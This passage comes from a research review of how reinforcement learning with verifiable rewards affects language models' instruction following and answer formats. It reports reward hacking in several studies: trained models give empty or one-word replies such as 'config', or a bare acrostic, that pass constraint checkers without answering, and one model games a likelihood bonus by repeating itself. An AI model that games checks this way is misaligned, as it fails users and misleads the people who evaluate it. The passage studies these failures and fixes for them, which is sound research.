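They first tested current frontier models, with three language models as judges. Models that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse answers. All of the models answered well without the constraint, so they had the necessary knowledge. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro's explanation in answer to one request got a quality rating of 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the check but was rated 2.00.

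This comparison can't show what caused the difference between models. The Olmo 3 checkpoints allow closer comparisons. In all three pairs that Yoon and colleagues tested, the checkpoint after RLVR satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers than the DPO checkpoint before it. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning also covered other tasks, so the constraint reward may not have caused the whole change.

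Yoon and colleagues therefore ran the training themselves. They used five configurations, which were Tülu 3 and two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with thinking mode on and off. The training set had 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each. Constraint training raised average constraint satisfaction from 26.98 to 44.93. Quality fell in all five configurations, from an average of 4.51 to 2.96.

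Their breakdown by prompt suggests that obeying a constraint doesn't have to make an answer worse. On prompts where the original model failed the check and the trained model passed, quality fell by 2.05 points. On prompts where both passed, it still fell by 1.26 points, even though the original model had met the same constraints with better answers. In one case, the models had to explain what a piece of code did without using any word more than five times. The original model gave a sound explanation, passed the check and scored 7. The trained model replied with the single word "config", which also passed, and scored 1.

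This fits the definitions of reward hacking more easily than format override does. A shorter response with less content can often meet a constraint more easily, so leaving content out earns reward. Format override puts a correct answer in the wrong place, whereas these models followed the format request but left out the answer.

### The term missing from the reward

Yoon and colleagues explain the failure with Bayes' rule. Let x be the request, c the constraints and y the response. A model that follows instructions well should favor responses that are probable given both x and c:

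p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) · p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The denominator is the same for every response, so the best response maximizes

log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

The first term is high when the response meets the constraints, and the verifier's reward is a proxy for it. The second term is high when the response is a likely reply to the request without the constraints. The verifier's reward doesn't measure this, so training can produce a response that almost nobody would give to the request.

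To estimate the missing term, they use the original model to compute the average log-probability of the response's tokens, given only the request. For the smaller Qwen3 model with thinking off, constraint training lowered this average from −1.50 to −5.91, which means the typical probability of a token fell from about 22% to 0.3%.

But when Yoon and colleagues tried to fix this by simply adding a bonus for likelihood, the model hacked the bonus by repeating itself, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. Its responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and quality fell to 1.91, even lower than with the constraint reward alone.

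### How CALIF sets the reward

Their solution, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), rewards a response when its likelihood falls within a certain range. Before training, the original model writes one response to the request with its constraints and another to the request alone. Yoon and colleagues compute the likelihood of both given only the request. The likelihood of the response written under constraints is the lower limit, ℓ₀, and that of the other response is the upper limit, ℓ₁.

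| Likelihood of the new response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below ℓ₀ | Share of constraints met |
| From ℓ₀ to ℓ₁ | Share of constraints met, plus 0.1 if it meets any |
| Above ℓ₁ | 0 |

A response below the lower limit may answer the request less well than the original model did, so it gets credit for the constraints but no bonus. A response within the range is at least as likely a reply as the original model's constrained response, and it earns the bonus. A response above the upper limit is more predictable than a normal, unconstrained answer, which may be a sign of repetition, so it earns nothing. If the sampled limits come out in reverse order, no response earns the bonus, and only responses up to ℓ₁ keep their constraint reward.

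Suppose ℓ₀ is −2, ℓ₁ is −1 and the prompt has two constraints. A response that meets both earns 1 if its likelihood is −5, 1.1 if it is −1.5 and 0 if it is −0.5. A response that meets only one earns 0.6 if its likelihood is −1.5. An empty response that meets both constraints can therefore still earn more than a good answer that misses one, so CALIF doesn't entirely remove the incentive to hack.

GRPO normalizes rewards within each group, so even a bonus of 0.1 can have a large effect. If all eight rollouts meet every constraint and four also fall within the range that earns the bonus, the mean reward is 1.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05. Those four get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. A bonus of 0.001 would give the same advantages, which may explain why quality stayed at about its original level for every bonus that Yoon and colleagues tried, from 0.001 to 1.

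Across the five configurations, CALIF raised satisfaction from 26.98 to 34.64, and quality ended at 4.59, slightly above where it began. The gain in satisfaction was about 43% of the almost 18 points gained with the constraint reward alone. Results for the smaller Qwen3 model, with thinking off, show which part of CALIF's design reduced the gain.

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Length (tokens) |
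|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Constraints only | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Constraints plus likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.00 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.67 | 3.51 | 780 |

Removing the upper limit recovers only 2 points of satisfaction, while removing the lower limit recovers more than 14 and brings back the very short responses. This suggests that much of the gain from the constraint reward came from responses that no longer answered the request. If so, most of the satisfaction CALIF loses was of little use.

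Strengthening the KL penalty to a weight of 0.05 preserved the constraint-trained model's original quality, but constraint satisfaction rose by less than a point. Giving the bonus to responses that a language-model judge rated highly worked better than the stronger penalty. Quality was higher than with CALIF in three of four comparisons, but constraint satisfaction was lower in all four.

Yoon and colleagues also used three benchmarks in which a language model grades responses against a list of criteria. CALIF improved on the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while the constraint reward alone did so in 14. The constraint reward beat CALIF in four comparisons, all on the same measure, which covers output format and length. Someone who mainly needs a particular format might still prefer the constraint reward, at least if another check catches empty answers.

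The quality scores come from language models, and the trained models have at most 8 billion parameters. CALIF also assumes that the original model answers the request well, since that model's responses set the limits. An average score of 4.59 out of 10 suggests that these models often didn't answer well, at least under constraints.

### The same failure in a company's training run

The problem also appeared in a model that T-Tech built for its own use. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov et al., 2026) describes how the company moved requests from more than 200 internal applications to this single model, based on Qwen3-32B. Errors in following instructions and formatting made up 37.9% of the failures the team found in real traffic, which gave them a practical reason to reward obedience. They generated 43,000 constraints with programs to check them, and trained on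 about 26,000 examples.

With a reward based only on these checks, the average reward rose while responses became much shorter. In one example, the system prompt required an acrostic whose lines began with the letters of "EXAMPLE". The user asked how many people in a sample of 250 would have allergies if one in five Americans did. The model wrote only the seven letters, one per line, which was the part that the program checked, and never gave the answer, 50.

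Tsymboi and colleagues adopted the reward of Pyatkin and colleagues but replaced its fixed quality threshold with one for each prompt. Separate thresholds make sense because a good answer to an awkward request may score lower than a mediocre answer to an easy one. A much larger model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and their average quality score became the threshold. A response that met the constraints but scored no higher than this average lost half a point. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with this reward satisfied 80.2% of individual instructions on a Russian version of IFEval, compared with 76.5% before reinforcement learning and 76.4% when trained with a penalty from a language-model judge.

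After the repair, the full-size constraint-trained model, with 32 billion parameters, satisfied 82.7% of IFEval prompts, up from 78.7%, but its score on T-Tech's own mix of tasks fell from 66.0 to 64.3. For deployment, T-Tech merged its weights with those of two other models, one trained for general quality and one for calling software tools. The merged model scored 69.6 on the company's tasks and 79.9% on IFEval, so it kept only about a third of the gain in instruction following.

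## The case that long reasoning, not the rewarded format, weakens obedience

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens between reading a request for hash marks and giving its answer. On this view, the request loses influence as the model reasons, no matter which format was rewarded, and training weakens obedience mainly by teaching the model to reason longer. If so, a model that learned long reasoning without any reward should disobey too. It should also break instructions unrelated to boxes, such as a word limit or a request to answer in Chinese.

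### Obedience on mathematics problems

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark, MathIF, to measure this. It adds constraints to 420 mathematics problems, from grade-school questions to AIME competition problems. The 15 basic constraints cover length, wording and language, format, and how a response begins or ends. For example, one forbids commas and another requires exactly three bullet points. Equal numbers of prompts have one, two and three constraints.

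A program checks each constraint. Hard accuracy is the share of prompts on which a response meets every constraint, while soft accuracy gives partial credit. A response that meets two of three constraints scores zero on hard accuracy and two thirds on soft accuracy.

| Model | Hard accuracy | Correct answers, no constraints | Correct answers, with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 50.7 | 71.4 | 64.3 |
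| Qwen3-32B | 43.8 | 72.6 | 70.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42.6 | 71.4 | 57.6 |
| s1-32B | 21.0 | 62.9 | 61.0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 15.5 | 65.5 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 9.1 | 46.9 | 37.1 |

Qwen3-14B had the highest hard accuracy of the 23 models. Fu and colleagues published the work at the ACL conference in 2026, but these scores come from their May 2025 preprint, so they are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

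Fu and colleagues argue that models often sacrifice obedience for correctness or the reverse. The better evidence for this trade-off is that models gave fewer correct answers when constraints were present, though a few models showed no fall. The weaker evidence is that, in the four models whose errors they broke down, responses that were both correct and compliant were rarer than responses that were only one of the two. We would expect this even if correctness and compliance were unrelated. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solved 31.7% of the constrained problems and met all constraints on 17.1%, so if the two were independent, about 5% of its responses would be both correct and compliant, 26% only correct and 12% only compliant.

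### Training with and without a reward

To find out which kind of training weakens obedience, Fu and colleagues trained four Qwen2.5 models in several ways. Supervised training used about 18,000 long, correct solutions written by another reasoning model, QwQ-32B. Reinforcement learning used GRPO with a reward for correct answers, and one variant added 0.1 to the reward when the model included the tags that mark off its reasoning. These are the hard accuracies on MathIF.

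| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 16.0 | 9.3 | 9.8 |
| Supervised | 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement | 7.9 | 7.6 | 7.1 | 8.6 |
| Reinforcement only | 9.5 | 10.5 | 8.3 | 7.9 |
| Reinforcement only, with tag bonus | 11.0 | 14.5 | 7.6 | 7.9 |

The result for Qwen2.5-7B supports the view well. Supervised training halved its hard accuracy without any reward, and reinforcement learning alone did less harm. So a model can become less obedient without being rewarded for a format. However, the supervised solutions all came from one model, so they may have taught that model's habits of presentation as well as its long reasoning. The tag bonus, which is itself a reward for format, restored most of the lost obedience.

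The other three columns are weaker evidence. With 420 prompts, a score near 10% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so most of the differences could be noise. The models also obeyed so rarely before training that their obedience could not fall much. By contrast, the Qwen model of Chang and colleagues complied with 95% of requests for hash marks before training.

A second experiment varied the length of the reasoning and kept the reward the same. Fu and colleagues continued reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with different limits on response length, and responses over the limit received no reward.

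| Limit on response length | Hard accuracy | Soft accuracy | Average mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.1 | 36.6 | 36.1 |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.1 | 39.9 | 28.7 |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.4 | 36.8 | 36.3 |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.9 | 35.9 | 40.0 |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.3 | 34.1 | 39.8 |

The model with the shortest limit became slightly more obedient than before, although the reward did not depend on following the constraints. Because every run had the same reward, this is the cleanest evidence that length matters. But the effect is small. The shortest and longest limits differ in hard accuracy by 20 of 420 prompts, a little under two standard errors.

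Fu and colleagues also compared responses from the same model and found that those with longer reasoning met fewer constraints. Difficulty could explain this result, because harder problems take more reasoning and models also obeyed less on them. The researchers therefore lengthened the reasoning by adding the word "Wait" each time the model was about to stop. On the grade-school problems, soft accuracy fell steadily as they raised the number of additions from two to eight. This test keeps the problems the same, but forcing a model to continue after it has finished may change its behavior for reasons other than the length of its reasoning.

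Repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's hard accuracy from 43.8% to 59.3%, while the share of correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. This fits the idea that the original request was too far from the answer. But repetition also adds emphasis, which might help a model overcome a learned preference, so the result doesn't favor either explanation.

### The same weights with and without reasoning

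A more direct test keeps the model's weights fixed and changes only whether it reasons before answering. In *When Thinking Fails* (2025), Li, Yu and colleagues told models to reason step by step and scored only their answers. They used IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions, and ComplexBench, whose 1,150 instructions combine interdependent constraints. In their May 2025 preprint, reasoning lowered the IFEval scores of 13 of 14 models and the ComplexBench scores of all 14. They extended the comparison to more than 20 models for NeurIPS later that year.

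The loss varied widely across models. On IFEval, Llama-3-8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%, with either prompted reasoning or its built-in thinking mode. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3%, compared with 85.2% for DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the reasoning training.

Li and colleagues read all 541 IFEval prompts and more than 1,000 from ComplexBench to see what had gone wrong. Reasoning often led models to overlook a simple constraint while they planned the content, or to add something helpful that broke a rule, such as an English translation in a response that had to be entirely in another language. But it helped with some constraints, such as producing valid JSON, putting quotation marks around a response and using a rare letter a set number of times. A request for a particular answer marker seems more like the constraints that reasoning helped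 with.

They then tried four remedies. One added examples of typical failures and their corrections to the prompt. Another had the model review its reasoning and its draft answer. The other two used reasoning only on some prompts, chosen by the model itself in one and by a trained classifier in the other.

| IFEval score | No reasoning | Reasoning | Examples | Review | Model chooses | Classifier chooses |
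|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 79.5 | 87.4 | 87.6 | 81.9 | 84.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 44.5 | 84.3 | 77.3 | 83.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 36.8 | 65.1 | 59.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 | 57.7 | 63.4 | 74.3 | 59.7 | 68.8 |

The results in the review column are hard to explain by length alone. A review puts still more text between the request and the final answer, yet Qwen2.5-7B scored almost 11 points higher with a review than with no reasoning. The content of the added text evidently matters as well as its length. Reviews helped less reliably on ComplexBench, where they lowered Llama-3-8B's score from 54.9% to 49.1%.

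A year later, Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, compared five sizes of Qwen3 on IFEval with thinking mode on and off. Thinking lowered the share of prompts on which a model met every constraint by only 0.6 to 3.5 points. But between 10% and 20% of prompts changed from pass to fail or from fail to pass, and the net drop was small because these changes partly offset each other. In Tencent's Hunyuan family, thinking raised the score for three models and left the fourth unchanged.

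Senthil Kumar sorted the constraints into groups after seeing the Qwen3 results. Thinking raised the pass rate by 5.3 points for constraints that require planning across the whole response, such as counting or coordinating its parts. It lowered the rate by 8.5 points for constraints on exact form, where one stray character can cause a failure. The same split appeared in all four Hunyuan models, whose results were not used to form the groups.

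Much of the harm to exact form came from the length of the final answer. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers with similar lengths, the loss shrank to about 2 points. A longer answer gives the model more chances to include a forbidden comma, which is a different mechanism from forgetting the request. The length of the reasoning had little relation to success. For constraints on exact form, longer reasoning went with slightly more success, with a correlation of about 0.18.

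### Attention to the constraint

Li and colleagues looked inside the models for a sign that instructions were losing influence. When a model writes a token, each of its attention heads distributes a total weight of 1 over the tokens before it, and the weights determine how much the head draws on each one. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to find the words in each prompt that stated a constraint, then measured how much attention the model gave those words while it wrote its answer, with and without reasoning. Attention to the constraint was lower after reasoning, across models, layers and both benchmarks.

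Some of this fall probably comes simply from having more tokens. If a head spread its attention evenly over 200 tokens, 20 constraint tokens would receive 10% of it. After 1,800 more tokens of reasoning, they would receive 1%. Real heads don't spread their attention evenly, but they still divide a fixed total among more tokens. The model may also have restated the constraint in its reasoning and attended to that copy, and this measure wouldn't count that attention. Li and colleagues say only that the shift in attention might explain part of the loss.

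### Instructions about the reasoning text

Users may also want to control the reasoning itself, for instance to read it in their own language. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow such instructions, using 300 questions and six kinds of instruction, including a word limit, JSON format and capital letters only. They gave six open models the same questions and instructions twice, applying the instruction once to the reasoning and once to the main response.

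On average, the models complied in 15.6% of their reasoning texts and 57.3% of their main responses. Qwen3-235B, which followed instructions best in its main responses, complied in 78.7% of them and in 25.0% of its reasoning texts. No model reasoned in JSON or in capitals when told to, but DeepSeek-R1 reasoned in the requested language every time. These results are from October 2025 and leave out commercial models whose reasoning wasn't available.

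Distance from the instruction can't easily explain why the reasoning complied less often than the main response, because the reasoning begins right after the instruction and the main response comes later. Kwon and colleagues suggest that developers use RLVR at large scale while paying little attention to the form of the reasoning. This is closer to the argument that training leaves unrewarded behavior unconstrained.

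The difficulty of the questions also seemed to matter, apart from the length of the reasoning. Across the five sources of questions, models complied more often where they answered more accurately, with an average correlation of 0.78. The correlation stayed positive for every model when Kwon and colleagues controlled for reasoning length. Perhaps a hard problem leaves the model less capacity to follow the instruction, however long the reasoning is, but five sources are too few to settle this.

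Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on reasoning that followed such instructions. This raised compliance in the model's reasoning from 11% to 27% but lowered accuracy from 77% to 73%. With more training, compliance reached 44% and accuracy fell to 68%.

### Obedience without shorter reasoning

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, include weaker instruction following among the side effects of RLVR. They call these effects "neither inevitable nor unique to RLVR", since similar ones appear after supervised training on reasoning and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. For instruction following, they interpret results from Fu and colleagues and Li and colleagues rather than running a new test. They recommend including instructions or format in the reward, or testing obedience separately.

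*Beyond the Trade-off* (2025) provides better evidence that the loss is avoidable. Ren, He and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to follow instructions. Programs checked constraints such as JSON format. For constraints that need judgment, such as imitating an author's style, they trained a small classifier on the model's own responses, using those written with the constraint in the prompt as positive examples and those written without it as negative ones. They therefore didn't need a stronger model as a judge. They introduced the constraints gradually, from one per prompt to five, and mixed in 6,430 mathematics and science questions with a reward for correct answers.

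| Model | IFEval before | IFEval after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 42.3 | 58.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.7 | 71.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.7 | 87.1 |

The 7-billion-parameter model's average on six tests of reasoning and knowledge stayed at 52.0%. Its scores on the two AIME competitions fell slightly, from 51.2% to 49.9% and from 38.7% to 36.0%, but other scores rose.

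In another run, Ren and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reason at length, which lowered its IFEval score from 73.9% to 72.3%. During the reinforcement learning that followed, its responses grew longer, especially on prompts with constraints, while its score rose to 83.9%. Long responses and obedience can therefore increase together when the reward covers both goals. However, on FollowBench, which tests instructions at several levels of difficulty, the score fell from 55.1% to 49.4% after the reasoning training and recovered only to 52.7% after the reinforcement learning.

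### What a format request costs

Another group of studies found that reasoning helped models cope with format requests, which seems at first to contradict this view. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked ten models to answer in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. They define the format tax as the accuracy a model loses when it is asked for one of these formats instead of choosing its own. For six open models, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles, the tax averaged about 5 points with thinking off. With thinking on, accuracy was roughly the same as or slightly above the matching score for free-form answers.

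They suggest that a format request makes the model show less of its working. With thinking off, 71% of the formatted responses were shorter than the free-form ones, and answers were most likely to become wrong where the length changed most. Thinking lets the model solve the problem before it writes in the requested format. But the models rarely used their thinking to plan the format, since at most about 3% of the sentences in their reasoning mentioned anything related to it.

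This study scored answers for correctness even when their format was wrong. With thinking off, only 55.7% of responses were in a valid format. When the software blocked every token that would break the format, validity rose to 92.2% but accuracy changed little, from 57.3% to 55.7%, so compliance can improve without accuracy improving. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick report validity only with thinking off, so we can't tell from the recovery in accuracy whether thinking made models more or less likely to use the requested format.

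Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that how much accuracy a model loses when asked for a format depends on how much capacity it has to spare. On 100 of the hardest problems from MATH, a detailed JSON request lowered the accuracy of Claude Haiku 4.5 from 88.7% to 52.5%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 89%. Much of Haiku's loss came from a limit of 2,048 tokens, which cut off 49% of its responses. With 8,192 tokens, its accuracy rose to 84.0%. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy also fell, by 28 points, but a longer limit hardly helped it.

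When Fan told the models to reason freely first and put the result into JSON afterward, they recovered most of the lost accuracy. Haiku reached 82.0%, compared with 54.3% when it had to do both at once, and GPT-4o-mini reached 56.7%, compared with 37.4%. Even Claude Opus 4.7 seemed to lose a little accuracy on AIME problems, scoring 96.2% without JSON and 91.0% with it. Extended thinking raised its JSON score to 94.7%, though with 133 problems these differences could be due to chance.

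One result weakens the claim that format requirements don't lower strong models' scores. When Fan later repeated the detailed JSON condition with Sonnet, it scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% in the original batch. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how the provider served the model, because Sonnet's other scores stayed stable, but an outside user can't check that.

### Better answers in the wrong place

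These findings are compatible if reasoning separately affects the chance that an answer is correct and the chance that it appears in the requested format. For example, a model might solve 75% of problems without thinking and use the requested format 95% of the time. If correctness and format are independent, about 71% of its responses are both correct and in the requested format. With thinking, it might solve 90% of the problems but use the requested format only 70% of the time, so 63% of its responses would meet both conditions. A lenient extractor would record a gain of 15 points, while a script that reads only the requested format would record a loss of 8.

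The same stretch of reasoning could cause both changes. It lets the model work through the problem, so the format no longer interferes with the mathematics. By the end, though, the format request is far back in the text, and the model may already have written the answer in its usual format while working. Copying that answer would then be easier than converting it to the requested format. This last step is a conjecture, but one could check it by looking for a boxed answer near the end of the reasoning in responses that ignored a request for hash marks.

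Fan's results are nearly the opposite of what Chang and colleagues found after boxed training. Fan found no parsing failures among the responses the models generated successfully, so the format held even as accuracy fell. After boxed training, the requested format disappeared, but accuracy held when measured with a lenient extractor.

### Scattered errors or a return to one format

A general loss of obedience and a learned preference predict different mistakes.

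| Observation | If long reasoning weakens obedience in general | If training taught a preference for the box |
|---|---|---|
| Failed requests for hash marks | Missing markers, stray text and various wrong formats | An answer in a box |
| Requests for a box | More failures too | Almost no failures |
| Unrelated requests, such as a language or word limit | More failures | Little change |
| Longer reasoning on the same problem | More failures | No particular change |

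MathIF supports the general account in the third row, since a habit of boxing answers can't explain why a model writes in the wrong language. But its scores show only whether a response met each constraint, not what the model wrote instead. Senthil Kumar's results also look like scattered errors, with prompts changing in both directions and small mistakes in exact form.

The crossed experiment by Chang and colleagues fits the preference column better, since nearly all the failures after boxed training were boxed answers and the models still followed requests for a box. The copies trained on hash marks practised reasoning just as much but kept following both requests, so reasoning practice was not enough to cause the failure in that set-up. Long thinking isn't necessary for the failure either, since the Qwen3 models in the study by Sang and colleagues sometimes made the same mistake with thinking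 mode off.

Still, a box in the wrong place shows what the model did when it didn't follow the request, but not why. Long reasoning might weaken the request's influence, while a learned preference determines which format the model uses instead. Most failures would then be boxed answers, as a preference predicts, but failures would also become more common as the reasoning grew longer. Adding the length limits of Fu and colleagues to the crossed design could test this, with one short-limit run and one long-limit run for each training format. If length alone had an effect, it would appear after both kinds of training. A combined effect would be largest after boxed training with the long limit, and only when the prompt asked for hash marks.

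## Whether the ability to obey is lost or only outweighed

A model that boxes its answer when asked to use hash marks may still be able to follow the request. Training may have strengthened its tendency to box answers until that tendency outweighs the instruction. In that case, a firmer prompt, an example or a little more training might restore obedience. Or training may have weakened the effect of the instruction itself, and the model would have to relearn how to follow it.

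A toy calculation shows the difference. Let a be the log-odds that the model uses hash marks instead of a box when the prompt doesn't request them, and let b be the amount a request adds to a. After a request, the chance of hash marks is 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b))). The values of a and b below are invented, chosen so that the model starts near Qwen's 95% compliance.

| | a | b | Hash marks when requested | Hash marks otherwise |
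|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −5 | 8 | 95% | 0.7% |
| Request outweighed | −9 | 8 | 27% | 0.01% |
| Request weakened | −5 | 4 | 27% | 0.7% |

Both damaged models disobey equally often, so a compliance rate can't tell them apart.

The crossed experiment by Chang and colleagues suggests that the request kept some of its effect. Even in the worst run, seed 87, about a fifth of responses gave an answer after the hash marks, a format the original model never used unless asked. Most of these responses also boxed the answer, as if both the habit and the request were affecting the output. Rewording the request did not restore obedience, since the same four seeds got worse under both paraphrases.

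### More success on average, fewer prompts within reach

The closest study of which abilities can still be recovered after training covers mathematics and checkable constraints, not answer markers. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) started from two base models, Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained one copy of each on 7,500 competition problems, using a verifier that read only boxed answers. They trained another copy on instructions with constraints, rewarding only responses that met every constraint. They then sampled 32 rollouts per prompt on both kinds of task.

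Mathematics training changed instruction following in two directions at once. The figures are changes in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, pass@1 | Qwen3-8B, best@32 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, pass@1 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, best@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | +6.5 | −9.8 | +7.9 | −11.4 |
| IFBench | +3.2 | −6.7 | +1.6 | −3.7 |

Before training, many prompts passed in some rollouts and failed in others. Training moved these prompts toward always passing or always failing. Suppose a model passes each of ten prompts 30% of the time. Its pass@1 is 30%, and its best@32 is almost 100%. If training makes it always pass four of the prompts and always fail the other six, pass@1 rises to 40% and best@32 falls to 40%.

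For Qwen3-8B, the fall on IFEval is about 53 of 541 prompts. This doesn't prove that the model became unable to follow those instructions. If its success rate on a prompt drops from 5% to 0.5%, the chance of at least one success in 32 tries drops from 81% to 15%. Some earlier successes may also have been luck. A base model's responses vary a lot, and a short one may contain no commas whether or not the prompt forbids them. Wei and colleagues describe the successful responses as too rare to sample, which is weaker than saying the ability is gone.

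### Constraint training and the first words of a solution

Constraint training harmed mathematics performance more than the reverse. The share of mathematics problems on which all 32 rollouts failed rose from 20.3% to 64.1%, and best@k on AIME fell at every tested k from 4 to 32.

Wei and colleagues also sorted the responses by their first 64 characters into step-by-step openings, such as "To solve" or "Let's", and direct answers, such as "The answer is". Direct answers gradually replaced the step-by-step openings. On instruction-following prompts, the share of responses that a language-model judge classified as superficial shortcuts, such as very short text or strings of placeholders, grew from 4.5% to 40.1%. At the end of training, 73.5% of the responses that passed the verifier were shortcuts. These resemble the empty but compliant answers that Yoon and colleagues found.

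To find where in a response training had changed the models, Wei and colleagues gave the original and trained versions the same partial responses and compared their next-token probabilities. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. The average divergence was highest at the first token for both models tested, both kinds of training and all three benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME after constraint training, it was 0.68, so the model had almost completely replaced its usual first words. On AIME, the first-token divergence was 10 to 107 times the average over the interior of the response.

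Most of the large changes reordered options that the model already ranked highly. At the 10% of positions where the trained and original models diverged most, the trained model's favorite token was among the original model's top three in 89% to 99% of cases. The opening of a mathematics solution after constraint training was an exception. There the trained models favored "Answer", but the original models gave the favored token a median rank of 14.5 in one case and 18 in the other, with average probabilities of 1.9% and 0.4%. So training can make a rare option dominant at the point where the choice matters most.

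In the next experiment, Wei and colleagues made the constraint-trained models begin with one of the original model's openings or with a step-by-step phrase, without changing the weights. Best@32 rose for both models, on AIME and on problems from MATH-500. At least part of the lost performance therefore came from how the models started rather than from an inability to solve the problems, which is good evidence that the ability was outweighed rather than lost.

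The reverse test gave mixed results. Making the original model start with a direct answer lowered best@32 for Qwen3-8B, but had no effect or helped for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When the same token was also inserted at later positions in Qwen3-8B's output, it suppressed step-by-step solutions only near the beginning.

These tests recovered mathematical performance after constraint training. Format override is a loss of obedience after mathematics training, and Wei and colleagues didn't try to restore instruction following in the same way. An opening also influences everything after it, while an answer marker comes at the end, when the model has usually finished the mathematics. A forced marker might be easier for the model to continue from, but it would show less about the rest of the model's behavior.

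### Why a dropped format stays dropped

If boxed training happens to make hash marks rarer, nothing in the reward pushes back.

Suppose the developer notices this and starts a second round of training that rewards answers after hash marks. The model must first produce such an answer by chance. GRPO learns only from groups in which some rollouts succeed and others fail, so it makes no update for a prompt if all eight rollouts use a box. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

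1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

| Success rate per rollout | Groups of eight with mixed results |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |

By this measure, the models of Chang and colleagues could still recover the format. Even seed 87, with 21% compliance, should give a second round of training plenty to reinforce, although the average could hide a split between questions where the model always complies and others where it never does. Their supervised control came closer to losing the ability, giving no correct boxed answers in 2,000 responses per seed after training on hash marks. A true rate above about 0.15% would probably have produced at least one, so no more than about 1% of groups would be mixed.

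Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, describe the same problem in general terms. Even with a fixed set of prompts, the policy determines which prompts give a training signal and which responses training reinforces. As the policy changes, it can become less likely to produce solutions it once found. If they become rare enough, it no longer samples the correct response it would need to recover.

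To isolate this effect, they saved the successful rollouts from GRPO runs and trained fresh copies of the model on them with supervised learning, either in their original order or shuffled. They measured forgetting as the gap between a model's best success rate on each prompt and its final rate. For Llama-3.2-3B on programming problems, the average gap was 12.4 points with the original order and 4.3 with the shuffled one, although both copies saw the same solutions. Forgetting was greater with the original order in all six settings, and replay, which mixes earlier successes back into training, reduced it in all six. The tasks were logic puzzles, mathematics and programming, so the experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't show how strongly it affects formats.

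Wei and colleagues showed how quickly the signal can run out by giving a constraint-trained model a second round of training, which consisted of 20 steps on mathematics.

| Result of 32 rollouts | Share of problems before | Share after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 65.6% | 50.8% |
| Mixed | 33.6% | 1.6% |
| All correct | 0.8% | 47.7% |

The share of mixed problems fell from 33.6% to 1.6%, apparently because the model came to solve most of them every time. That was the purpose of the training, so the fall is not a sign of damage. But the model still failed every time on the other half of the problems, and it had almost no mixed groups left to learn from. Mathematics training straight from the base model had reduced the all-wrong share to 11.7%, though in a longer run.

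The same figures count against a strict version of the trap. In 20 steps, the model went from reliably solving almost none of the problems to reliably solving nearly half, which looks more like recovering an ability than learning one from scratch. The share of problems with only wrong answers also fell by about 15 points, so learning on some problems probably helped with others that had shown no successes. This spillover could be strong for answer markers because the same four characters are right for every question. But step-by-step openings did not return to their level under ordinary mathematics training.

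### Attempts to prevent the loss

Wei and colleagues tried three ways to preserve both mathematical accuracy and instruction following. When they trained a model on mathematics first and constraints second, they varied the weight of the KL penalty from 0 to 0.12. Lower weights only delayed the fall in mathematical accuracy. The highest weight preserved most of that accuracy but allowed the smallest gain in instruction following.

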